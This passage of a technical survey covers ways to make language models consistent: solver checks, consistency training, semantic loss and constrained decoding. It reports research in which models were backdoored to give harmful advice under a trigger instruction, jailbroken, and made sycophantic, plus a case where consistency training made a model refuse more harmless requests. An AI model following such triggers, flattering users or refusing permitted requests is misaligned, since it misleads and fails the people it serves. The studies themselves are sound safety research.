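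The rules written for a solver can also be used in training. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* shows how to turn logical formulas into a training penalty, which would teach a model to satisfy them without a solver.

### Correcting answers or withholding them

When AWS's service finds a contradiction, it reports the finding but does not block or rewrite the response itself. The customer's software can then show the response, have a model rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

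In November 2026 the software magazine InfoQ published *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, a benchmark of six layers meant to make language models more reliable. It reports that voting and self-correction did not recover accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. The article recommends replacing generated text with exact lookups where possible, and fixing the initial data extraction before adding more checks.

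The article also advises developers to track yield, the amount of usable output, as well as accuracy. Suppose a system extracts 1,000 records, 900 of them correct, and a layer then withholds 80 wrong records and 40 correct ones. Accuracy among the remaining 880 rises from 90% to 97.7%, but the number of correct records falls from 900 to 860. The layer has not corrected any records, but this may still be a good trade for a hospital, which can have a person review the withheld ones.

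BeliefBank, by contrast, corrected many answers, because its questions had only two possible answers and rejecting one left the other. A solver that rules out 1987 as the year of a film's release still has not found the right year. ConCoRD can choose among several answers, but only those that the model produces. In a test on questions about pictures, it raised one model's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6%. The right answer was among the model's top two for 82.4% of questions, so that was the highest accuracy possible from choosing between those two.

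Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), a blog post from a small software project, describes another layer that corrects answers. Five small models answered the same questions and cited supporting passages. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and a fixed rule then chose among the answers. The project reports 91 fixes and 12 new mistakes, along with a failed safety test. Unlike a solver working on one model's answers, this layer could choose among several models' answers and use evidence from outside the models. That evidence can also be wrong, and the post gives the example of a passage that calls Sydney the capital of Australia and so supports the answer "Sydney".

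A person can also supply the missing knowledge. In a small trial with BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues had someone correct the answers that were still wrong after the first tenth of the questions, which averaged about six wrong answers. By the end, F1 and consistency had each risen by two percentage points more than the corrections alone would have raised them, because the solver used the corrected answers to fix others.

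## The case for training consistency into the model

Set-LLM needs marked options, a claim ledger needs a list of permitted claims, and a logic solver needs rules, so someone has to specify in advance what must stay consistent. Nobody can list every way a user might reword a question or hint at an opinion. Pres and colleagues argue for the more general remedy of training the model on groups of related questions and scoring its answers together.

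### Why score answers together?

Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it doesn't penalise a model for agreeing with two users who hold opposite opinions on a factual question. Pres and colleagues think better data and better prompts are unlikely to solve such problems as long as answers are scored separately.

They accept that consistency could emerge from ordinary training if the data covered enough cases. But developers have already used much of the text on the public internet, and models still contradict themselves.

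Pres and colleagues also want to train the model to behave consistently rather than change the network's design. They think that building structure into networks has often brought small gains compared with scaling them up. A general-purpose network keeps its speed and flexibility and can learn relations that nobody knows how to build in. For example, a model might state that it would refuse one request but answer another. Training can reward the model when its behaviour matches that description, but no attention mask could enforce the match.

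The practical argument for training is that recognising a contradiction is easier than writing consistent answers. A second language model can compare two answers, often without knowing which is right, so the method takes little work to apply to new subjects. But the second model can make mistakes, much as a language model can mistranslate a sentence for a solver.

One objection is that a model could learn to avoid contradictions by never committing to an answer. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers. They do not aim for perfect consistency, and they say it is still unclear when consistency training makes a model more reliable and when it makes the model too rigid.

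### Three forms of the objective

Let L(θ) be the ordinary training objective for a model with weights θ, where higher is better. The consistency score φ is again 0 for a consistent group of answers and −1 otherwise, and E[φ] is its average. Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine the training objective with the consistency score.

The hard form looks for the best weights among those that satisfy the constraint:

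maximise L(θ) subject to E[φ] = 0

The soft form subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

maximise L(θ) + λE[φ]

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. If the model contradicts itself on 10% of pairs and λ is 2, it loses 0.2. A developer can train this way by using φ as part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

The projection form finds the closest set of output probabilities that satisfies the constraint and trains the model towards it. In practice, researchers usually have the model answer related questions many times, keep the groups of answers that agree, and fine-tune the model on those.

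When asked about the two Indian films, Claude always said that *Taal* came out later with the titles in their original order, but said the opposite in 23 of 25 runs when they were swapped. If a developer paired these answers at random, only 8% of the pairs would be consistent, and all of them would put *Taal* later. Fine-tuning on those pairs would teach Claude that *Taal* came out later, whether or not it did.

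Even the hard form constrains an average during training. Because φ is never above 0, an average of exactly 0 would rule out every contradiction on the inputs in that average, but not on questions that users ask later. An average of 0 is also very hard to achieve, because φ jumps between −1 and 0 and gives ordinary training no slope to follow. Pres and colleagues conclude that developers must enforce hard constraints when the model is running, for instance with constrained decoding or by discarding outputs that break the rule. They therefore rely on the other camp's preferred methods for guarantees.

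An average just below 0 is easier to reach, but the remaining failures may all concern the same kind of question. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) show how serious this can be. They fine-tuned small models for three tasks: deciding when to use a software tool, refusing harmful requests, and ranking passages of text. One version of the training required the constraint to hold on average. The other gave every training example its own penalty, which grew as long as the model broke the constraint on that example.

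Separate penalties reduced the average constraint loss among the worst 5% of test examples from 120 to 2.4 in the ranking task, from 18 to 9.4 in the tool task, and from 0.31 to 0.09 in the safety task. In the ranking task, making the average constraint stricter did not remove the large failures. These constraints apply to single outputs, but a consistency score averaged over pairs could hide failures in the same way.

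### Teaching a model to ignore a cue

Most experiments on consistency training concern invariance, and sycophancy in particular. Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works in four steps:

1. The developer takes a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with the options 5 and 4.
2. The current model answers it.
3. The developer makes a second version of the prompt with a misleading cue, such as a user who says they like the answer 5.
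4. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives its original answer to the version with the cue.

If y is the original answer, the training loss is

−log p(y | prompt with the cue)

The method needs no answer key because the training target is the model's own answer to the clean question. If that answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat it when a user suggests a different one.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that training a model on its own answers also keeps the targets up to date. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own answers, it scored 89.1%.

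Training reduces the need for hand-written rules, but people still have to think of what might go wrong and choose the cues. In the jailbreak experiments, the researchers also had to filter out prompts on which the model already behaved badly.

### Matching internal states

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training, which compares the network's internal vectors instead of its answers. The method trains the network so that its vectors for the prompt with the cue resemble the original network's vectors for the clean prompt. Its loss is the average of

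‖h(prompt with the cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and all compared tokens, where h is a vector in the network being trained and h₀ is the matching vector in the original network.

The cue has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the method compares only the longest ending that the two prompts share. This ending is the whole question if the user's opinion comes first, but almost nothing if the opinion comes last.

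Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the clean vectors into the network while it processed the prompt with the cue. Copying them at every layer raised the share of questions on which Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%, while copying them at only one layer raised it to 65%. Training raised it to 64%, achieving about two-fifths of the gain from copying at every layer. Developers can't use copying in a real chatbot because it requires a clean version of every user's message.

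### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on prompts in which a user preferred a wrong answer, using questions from three datasets. They then tested the models with the same type of cue on MMLU questions, which were not used in training. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer. The last column shows the results of preference tuning on the same pairs of prompts.

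| Model | Before training | Matching answers | Matching internal states | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Both kinds of consistency training raised the Gemma models' scores by 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini's score rose much less, perhaps because it had less room to improve. No model reached 100%, which is almost impossible on this measure because a model sometimes picks the suggested answer through an error unrelated to the suggestion. Accuracy on the ordinary questions rose or fell by at most 2.5 points.

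The researchers also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. On one test, matching answers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while matching internal states reduced it only to 52.2%. But matching answers also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with matched answers and to 95.2% with matched internal states. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would fix much of this. The jailbreak tests mixed types the model had seen in training with new ones, so the results do not show how well it resisted the new ones.

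Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) got quite different results in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They measured how much more often a model chose the suggested answer when given a cue, which excludes mistakes it would have made anyway. Averaged over five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, training to match answers left 95% of this effect on MMLU, while training to match internal states left 3%. Matching answers also failed to reduce the average jailbreak success rate, which went from 35% to 36% on the same test.

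The two teams used different training data and partly different models, so it is hard to say which method is better in general. A developer could not safely assume that either result would hold for another model.

Whether it is better to match answers or internal states also depends on the problem. Gautam and colleagues studied conversations in which a user rejects the model's answers 20 times in a row, after which Gemma 3 27B often writes text that resembles distress. On conversations with new opening requests, matching answers reduced the share of highly distressed final responses from 62.4% to zero, while matching internal states raised it to 89.6%. Most of such a conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the network has no useful internal state to match, but it can still be trained to give a calm answer.

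### What preference tuning does to consistency

Preference tuning can cause sycophancy, because people often like answers that agree with them. Pres and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 after users complained that the model agreed with them too much. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's stated confidence a worse guide to how often it is right.

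Developers can use preference tuning to train for consistency instead. Irpan and colleagues treated the model's answer to the clean prompt as the better response and its answer to the prompt with the cue as the worse one. This worked better than the other methods on the smallest model, but it raised the rate at which Gemini followed wrong suggestions from 14% to 27%. One possible reason is that Gemini usually resisted the cue already, so many of the "worse" answers may have been good, and the training pushed the model away from them.

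Preference tuning had similarly mixed effects on how closely models kept to their sources. It hurt Tulu 3 but helped He and colleagues' model.

### Turning logical rules into a loss

Training can also teach a model to follow logical rules. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) describes its method, LoCo-LMs, as a middle ground between large-scale fine-tuning and handing the reasoning to outside tools. The method uses the kind of rules a solver would check, but only during training.

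The method builds on semantic loss, which *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines as the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to statement A, that a dolphin is a fish, and 0.6 to statement B, that a dolphin has gills. The rule is that A implies B. If the model answers the two questions separately, the probability of each combination of answers is the product of the individual answers' probabilities.

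| Fish | Gills | Probability | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | no |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |

The rule holds with probability 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.64, so the loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.446. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. It can use ordinary gradient descent because the loss, unlike φ, changes smoothly with the probabilities.

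Training can reduce the loss here in two ways. Raising the probability of gills to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.094, and lowering the probability of fish to 0.1 reduces it to 0.041. Only the second change brings the model closer to the truth, so LoCo-LMs need some known facts as well as rules, just as a solver needs some reliable answers.

Training consistency into a model is appealing because the model might then apply a rule to facts that were not in its training data. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, tested this with things the model had not seen during fine-tuning. The trained model was more accurate and more consistent than the original Macaw model, and it also beat a version of ConCoRD, which uses a solver to correct Macaw's answers.

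Semantic loss had the clearest advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on facts when data were scarce. With 5% to 10% of the facts available, it gave better results on conclusions the model had not seen. With 75%, ordinary fine-tuning did about as well on the conclusions, because the model could memorise many of them directly. Calanzone and colleagues report that the later version also extends to unseen facts if they resemble those used in training. A model trained on rules about sparrows might therefore do better on robins than on an unrelated subject such as mortgages.

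*Logically Consistent Language Models* (2024), a preprint on the same method, tests whether training models on some kinds of logical rule improves their consistency on others. The rules include negation, implication and its reverse form, in which a false conclusion means the premise is false too.

Semantic loss is harder to apply to whole texts than to yes-or-no answers. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so finding the probability that a text obeys a rule could mean adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible texts. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) avoids this by having the model write a sample and applying the rule only to texts close to it. The method improved consistency in several tasks but leaves most possible texts out of the calculation.

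The loss may also add little where ordinary training already teaches the rule. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested it on 18 prediction tasks and found that it changed the average F1 by at most 0.02. The gains were larger on heavily constrained tasks, such as sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15. Similarly, Zhang found that a training penalty on illegal tokens mattered less as ordinary training progressed.

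### How far trained consistency carries

A developer who trains a model to ignore one misleading cue usually hopes it will ignore others too. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They trained two models with a single cue, an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on much harder questions with that cue and five new ones. The new cues included a user's suggestion, a fun fact about a wrong option and a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

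Matching answers made both models follow the trained cue less often. On the new cues, Llama 3.1 8B also improved on average, but GPT OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, did not, mainly because it followed the planted answer more often than before. The planted answer was the only new cue that used a conversation with several turns, so the training may have taught the model something specific to single questions.

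Imran and colleagues propose an alternative called rate matching, which did reduce the average effect of the new cues on both models. The model answers each version of a question 128 times. Suppose it chooses the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time without it. The reward for each response to the version with the cue is

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where p is 0.40, p₀ is 0.05, and T is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 if it does not. A response that follows the cue therefore gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that resists it gets −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. As the two rates approach each other, the rewards shrink to zero.

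Rate matching doesn't require every pair of answers to agree. If a model answers yes 70% of the time to both versions of a question, its rates match, but two randomly chosen answers will differ 42% of the time. Rate matching also lets the model mention the cue in its reasoning, whereas matching whole answers made both models mention it less, even when they still followed it. Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for matching whole answers, but it used much more computation per question.

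Gautam and colleagues found that consistency training on one identity transferred to many others. Gemma 3 27B sometimes starts to answer as a historical figure after reading a list of harmless facts about that person. They trained it by matching answers, using only facts about Hitler, and tested it on Hitler and 43 other people and characters. It stopped adopting any of these identities.

In another experiment, they used three models previously fine-tuned to give harmful advice when a particular instruction was present. On one dataset, about dangerous sports, the instruction produced harmful behaviour in 29% to 40% of responses. Training on fewer than 200 examples of matched answers reduced this to almost zero, and reworded or indirect versions of the instruction then produced harmful behaviour in at most 3% of responses. On two other datasets, a strongly worded general instruction to be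 malicious still had a noticeable effect after training.

Their results on sycophancy are less encouraging. On held-out questions similar to those in training, matching internal states almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer. On a separate test about opinions on topics such as politics and philosophy, the same models still agreed with the user 80% of the time, down from 90%. A model with no sycophancy would agree 50% of the time. Matching answers reduced the average to 78%, but most of the drop came from one model, Gemma 3 27B, which fell from 92% to 46%. The other four stayed between 83% and 93%.

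Transfer from one problem to another is even less predictable. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B on jailbreaks by matching answers, with no examples of sycophancy in the training. Afterward, a suggested answer had only 42% of its original effect, but the success rate of jailbreaks barely changed, from 49% to 51%. In other cases, training against one problem made another worse.

Pres and colleagues hope that training on many relations at once will teach models to be consistent in general, much as training on varied instructions teaches them to follow new ones. The experiments by Irpan, Gautam and Imran mostly used one type of problem at a time, so they do not settle whether this would work. Gautam and colleagues got negative results when they combined different consistency methods, together or one after another, but combining methods is not the same as training on a wide range of relations.

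## What enforcement costs in accuracy and expressiveness

People who prefer training often object that hard constraints make a model less accurate or limit what it can express. Researchers have studied these effects most closely for constrained decoding.

### How masking changes the odds

Suppose a model writes five-digit strings of 0s and 1s, and any string that starts with 1 must be all 1s. The 17 valid strings are 11111 and the 16 that start with 0. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example with the digits swapped.

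If the model generates every digit at random, each of the 32 strings has a probability of 1/32. The most faithful way to apply the rule is to discard the 15 invalid strings and scale up the rest by the same factor, which gives each valid string a probability of 1/17. This is called exact conditioning, because it uses the model's probabilities conditional on the string being valid.

A constrained decoder works one digit at a time and removes only the digits that would make a valid string impossible. It removes nothing at the first step, because both 0 and 1 can begin a valid string. The model picks 1 half the time, and the decoder then forces four more 1s.

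| String | No rule | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11111 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 0 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 15 invalid strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Masking produces 11111 far too often because it ignores how unlikely the model was to finish that string without help. The correction is to weight each token by the chance of a valid ending. Let p(v) be the model's probability for token v, and let Φ(v) be the probability that the model, left alone, would go on to finish a valid string after choosing v. By Bayes' rule,

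P(v | valid) = p(v)Φ(v) / Σ p(u)Φ(u), summed over every permitted token u

After a 0, every ending is valid, so Φ(0) = 1. After a 1, the model has to pick 1 four more times, so Φ(1) = (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. Therefore

P(first digit = 0) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/16) = 16/17

The 16 strings that start with 0 share this probability equally, so each gets 1/17, and 11111 gets the remaining 1/17.

The distortion can be just as large when the model has strong preferences. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives an example in which the only valid strings are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "b" 40% of the time but completes "ba" in only 1% of those cases. It starts with "a" the other 60% of the time and stops there in 10% of those cases. Exact conditioning would produce "ba" about 6% of the time, but masking produces it 40% of the time.

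In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), Nie, Meng and colleagues prove that masking matches exact conditioning only when Φ is the same for every permitted token. They measure the gap as the largest difference between the probabilities the two methods give any event. In the example with digits, the gap is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model writing small JSON objects, with 3 to 24 valid outputs, the gap ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

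Masking can also make a model look more reproducible. Two masked runs of the example give the same string 27% of the time, compared with 6% under exact conditioning. A user might mistake the extra agreement for model confidence, when it comes entirely from the masking.

### Correcting the odds

Computing Φ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid endings. If a grammar permits ten tokens at each of the next 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ endings, and the network would have to score them all. Nie and colleagues prove that for context-free grammars in general, even with a simple model that ignores the preceding text, the problem is at least as hard as a large family of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

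One alternative is to let the model write freely and discard every invalid output. The valid outputs keep the relative probabilities the model gave them, but there may be very few. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model with 8 billion weights to write test files for a database program. Only 2 of 500 files fit the grammar, so each valid file would take about 250 attempts.

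They propose a cheaper method that starts with a masked output and improves it step by step. At each step, the software keeps the beginning of the current text, has the masked decoder write a new ending, and decides whether to switch to the new text. It is more likely to switch if the model finds the new text probable, and less likely if masking produces that text too easily. If w is the current text and w′ the new one, the probability of switching is

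min(1, P(w′)q(w | w′) / P(w)q(w′ | w))

where P is the unconstrained model's probability for a text and q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ from w. Nobody has to add up the probabilities of all valid texts, because that total cancels out.

In the example with digits, suppose the decoder writes each new string from scratch. It proposes 11111 sixteen times as often as any other string, so the method accepts a move from another string to 11111 only one time in 16. After enough steps, all 17 strings are equally likely. Every intermediate text is valid, so the user can stop at any time. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used the method to write varied inputs for finding software bugs, and these exercised more of the tested programs' code than inputs generated by masking alone.

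Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by training a very small model to estimate Φ. They have the language model write 1,000 texts without constraints and record which are valid. The small model learns to predict validity from the candidate token and information the decoder already has about its place in the grammar. During writing, the small model's estimate is used to adjust the probabilities of the permitted tokens, so the output still always obeys the grammar.

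A simple version brought the odds closer to exact conditioning on 12 of 14 grammars for formulas about computer arithmetic. It took an average of 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking alone and 16.6 for an older method that learns from dead ends. It also helped on three of four database queries but made the fourth worse. The small model has to be retrained for each new grammar or language model, which takes minutes.

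Looking one token ahead takes even less computation, but Nie and colleagues found that it closed only 14% of the gap on a grammar of nested brackets and could worsen the odds for JSON. For JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid outputs, they could compute Φ exactly and close the gap completely.

These corrections matter most to people who want varied samples or reliable probabilities. They do not necessarily make the model's answers more accurate, because they restore its own preferences, which may be wrong.

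### When masking cannot reduce accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions masking cannot make a correct answer less likely than it was without the rule. If p(y) is the unconstrained model's probability for answer y, and y obeys the rule, its probability under masking is

q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, and T is the number of tokens. No Z can be greater than 1, so q(y) is at least p(y).

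This is compatible with the distortion in the digit example. Masking left the probability of each string starting with 0 at 1/32, the same as without the rule. That is low only in comparison with exact conditioning, which would have raised it to 1/17.

The proof requires that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer be the same with and without masking, that the correct answer obey the rule, and that a badly formatted answer count as wrong. Experiments that break one of these conditions can show a loss of accuracy that masking did not cause.

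### Why experiments disagree

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam and colleagues reported that models did worse when they had to reason inside JSON than when they could reason freely. The company behind Outlines, an open-source decoder, replied that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained tests differed in other ways.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights on short puzzles, such as solving arithmetic problems and tracking who holds a key. In one version the prompt asked for JSON, and in another a decoder enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

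| Measure | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Output matches the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is right | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is right and usable by software | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output matches the schema but is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The fall from 19.7% to 11.0% counts right answers in broken JSON as correct. For a program that needs valid JSON, enforcement lowered the share of right and usable answers by only one percentage point. On arithmetic it raised that share slightly, from 3.3% when the format was requested to 5.3% when it was enforced. But enforcement also made failures harder to detect, because a program can catch broken JSON and retry, but it will accept a wrong answer in the right format.

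An answer-only schema also keeps the model from working through a problem before it answers. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that limiting a model to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning beforehand, reduces what it can compute.

Ray's most striking result comes from giving a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Every output matched the schema, whether the prompt asked for JSON or the decoder enforced the schema. But the share of outputs with the right details fell from 91.5% with prompting to 48.0% with enforcement. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes.

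Masking alone is unlikely to explain this drop. The model was already writing valid JSON every time, so removing invalid tokens should have changed almost nothing. The proof from Nguyen and colleagues implies that accuracy should not have fallen unless something else differed. The prompts may have differed, or the decoder may have allowed only some valid layouts, such as one order of fields. Such details can matter, since Ray found that another model's accuracy depended on which server software ran it. All 104 wrong outputs under enforcement had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error, which also suggests a specific problem with that field.

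The loss still affects anyone who uses that setup. Whatever the cause, it is sensible to measure correctness separately from validity and to test the exact software that will run in production, as Ray advises.

Two studies that tested Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show how much the prompt can matter. With enforced JSON, the model got 15.3% right in *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) and 86.7% in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Galeone and colleagues gave the model no instructions about the format, so the decoder forced it into JSON that the prompt hadn't asked for, and more than half of its outputs were exact duplicates. Nguyen and colleagues described the JSON in the prompt and asked the model to reason in one field before answering in another. The studies also used different software. Because both enforced JSON, the 71-point gap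 between them doesn't measure how much masking lowers accuracy.

Galeone and colleagues report that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as free writing. Their own company's tool, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, got Gemma to 87.4% at about the speed of free writing. This is good evidence that a better prompt can help a lot, but they did not test the improved prompt together with constrained decoding. Enforcement does not have to be slow, since Geng and colleagues found that Guidance reduced the time per token.

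### Matched comparisons

Nguyen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of masking by keeping the prompt and required format the same. They used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, ten to solve problems and one to extract answers from the other models' reasoning. The table shows some of their GSM8K results. In the last two columns, the model reasons in ordinary text and then gives its answer in JSON.

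| Model | Reasoning in JSON, requested | Reasoning in JSON, enforced | Free reasoning, then JSON requested | Free reasoning, then JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 86.7% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61.0% | 69.9% | 47.1% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.2% | 91.9% | 90.4% | 93.9% |

Enforcement helped in every row, but the largest gains depend on strict marking. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model put correct JSON inside a code block, as many models do. Galeone and colleagues saw Gemma do this with every answer when their prompt asked for JSON. One line of ordinary code could take the JSON out of the block, so the rise from 0% to 86.7% is probably weak evidence about the model's ability to solve the problems.

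Ruling out impossible answers can improve accuracy. One task was to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely and then answered in JSON, and enforcing only the format made no difference. When the decoder also required exactly four letters, the score rose to 71.0%. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday". With the four-letter rule, it wrote "aady", which was consistent with its reasoning, even though the rule specified only the length of the answer.

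Rules about the reasoning itself were less reliable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one Qwen model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6 points. The proof does not cover such rules, because they change the reasoning that leads to the answer.

The proof also leaves open whether reasoning inside JSON lowers accuracy. In a harder version of the letters task, with eight names, Llama 3 8B scored 2.4% when it reasoned inside enforced JSON and 28.7% when it reasoned freely first. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the prompt's request for JSON rather than to masking. They can't separate the two causes for this model, because none of its unenforced JSON outputs were readable.

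Ray found, as did Nguyen and colleagues, that it usually works better to let a model reason freely and enforce the format only at the end. On GSM8K, this was at least as accurate as reasoning inside enforced JSON for all nine models tested. In a smaller experiment by Ray with four models, 40.7% of answers were both correct and usable with this approach, compared with 26.8% with the answer-only schema. The format of the reasoning isn't guaranteed, so this approach suits a program that needs only a valid final answer.

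### Training the model under the constraint

A developer can also keep the constraint and train the model to work well within it. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that would normally describe an event as a "great" or "huge" success. The grammar forbids both words, so the model picks the most probable permitted word, "real", and continues with "disaster". The output satisfies the grammar but means the opposite of what the model would have written without it. After training, the model chooses "major success".

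Their method does not need any correct answers to learn from:

1. For each input, the model writes three outputs under the grammar, and a beam search adds a fourth.
2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output without the grammar. One score measures how probable the output is given the input, and the other measures how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the output.
3. Reinforcement learning makes outputs with above-average combined scores more probable and the others less so.

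The reconstruction score discourages vague outputs that would be probable for almost any input. Training with only one of the two scores sometimes made the model worse than before. For example, the smallest model's result on classifying research abstracts fell from 0.384 to 0.288 with only the first score and to 0.309 with only the second. Training with both raised it to 0.394.

Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on three tasks: classifying abstracts, finding names in text and translating English into a written notation for sign language. On a scale of 0 to 100, the trained models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than the same models with ordinary constrained decoding, with gains ranging from 1.0 to 22.8 points. The outputs are still guaranteed to follow the grammar after training, and the trained models generate text as fast as before.

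The experiment shows that training can make up for at least some of the harm done by forbidding a model's preferred wording. It doesn't show how large that harm was, because it compares constrained models only with each other. The two camps' methods work together here, since the grammar guarantees the form and training improves the content. However, every new grammar requires new training. At finding names, the untrained model with beam search did better than the trained model, though beam search takes more computation for every output.

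### Valid text and all valid text

A system that produces only valid text may be unable to produce some valid texts. Theorists call the ability to produce every valid text "breadth" and have proved that it can conflict with validity.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, consider a program that receives examples from an unknown language, here meaning any infinite set of valid strings. The program has a possibly infinite list of possible languages, and every string in the true language eventually appears among the examples. They prove that a program can always reach a point after which everything it writes is new and valid. However, it may cover only a small part of the language.

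Suppose, for example, that the true language is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some unknown minimum upwards. After the examples 3, −5 and 12, a program can safely write 13, which belongs to every language that fits them. The examples don't determine whether −6 is valid. If the program never goes below the smallest example so far, it never makes a mistake, but it may always leave out infinitely many valid numbers. Treating every number as valid from some point on would be a mistake if the language has a minimum. More examples can't rule out a minimum, because it could always be lower than any of them.

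In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas prove that a large class of models, including next-token predictors, cannot achieve both validity and breadth for most collections of possible languages. The proof assumes that the model learns only from valid examples and must eventually cover the whole language without errors. If the model also sees examples labelled as invalid, it can achieve both for any list of possible languages.

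A developer who writes a schema already knows the rule, so a correct decoder can block every invalid document and allow every valid one. The theorem is therefore not an argument against constrained decoding. It matters more for properties that nobody can write down as a grammar, such as whether a text is true. A model has to learn these from examples, and preference tuning provides some bad examples as well as good ones. The theory so far gives some support to training, though real models do not have to meet the theorem's perfect standard.

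Hard constraints reduce breadth when the rule is narrower than the task. A claim ledger, for example, excludes findings that its designers did not foresee. A poorly fitting rule can also reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked four Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to these two words left accuracy almost unchanged. When the decoder instead forbade both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points, even though the models could still express either judgement.

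### Rules that the data already obey

Enforcing a rule need not reduce a model's accuracy or expressiveness if all the text the model should produce already obeys the rule. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies one such rule, which concerns how models split text into tokens.

Before training, software called a tokeniser converts text into tokens, always splitting the same text the same way. GPT-2's tokeniser, for example, turns "the" into a single token. But the model can also produce the same word from two tokens, "t" and "he", a split that never appears in the training data. Vieira and colleagues call the tokeniser's own split canonical and enforce it by giving all other splits a probability of zero.

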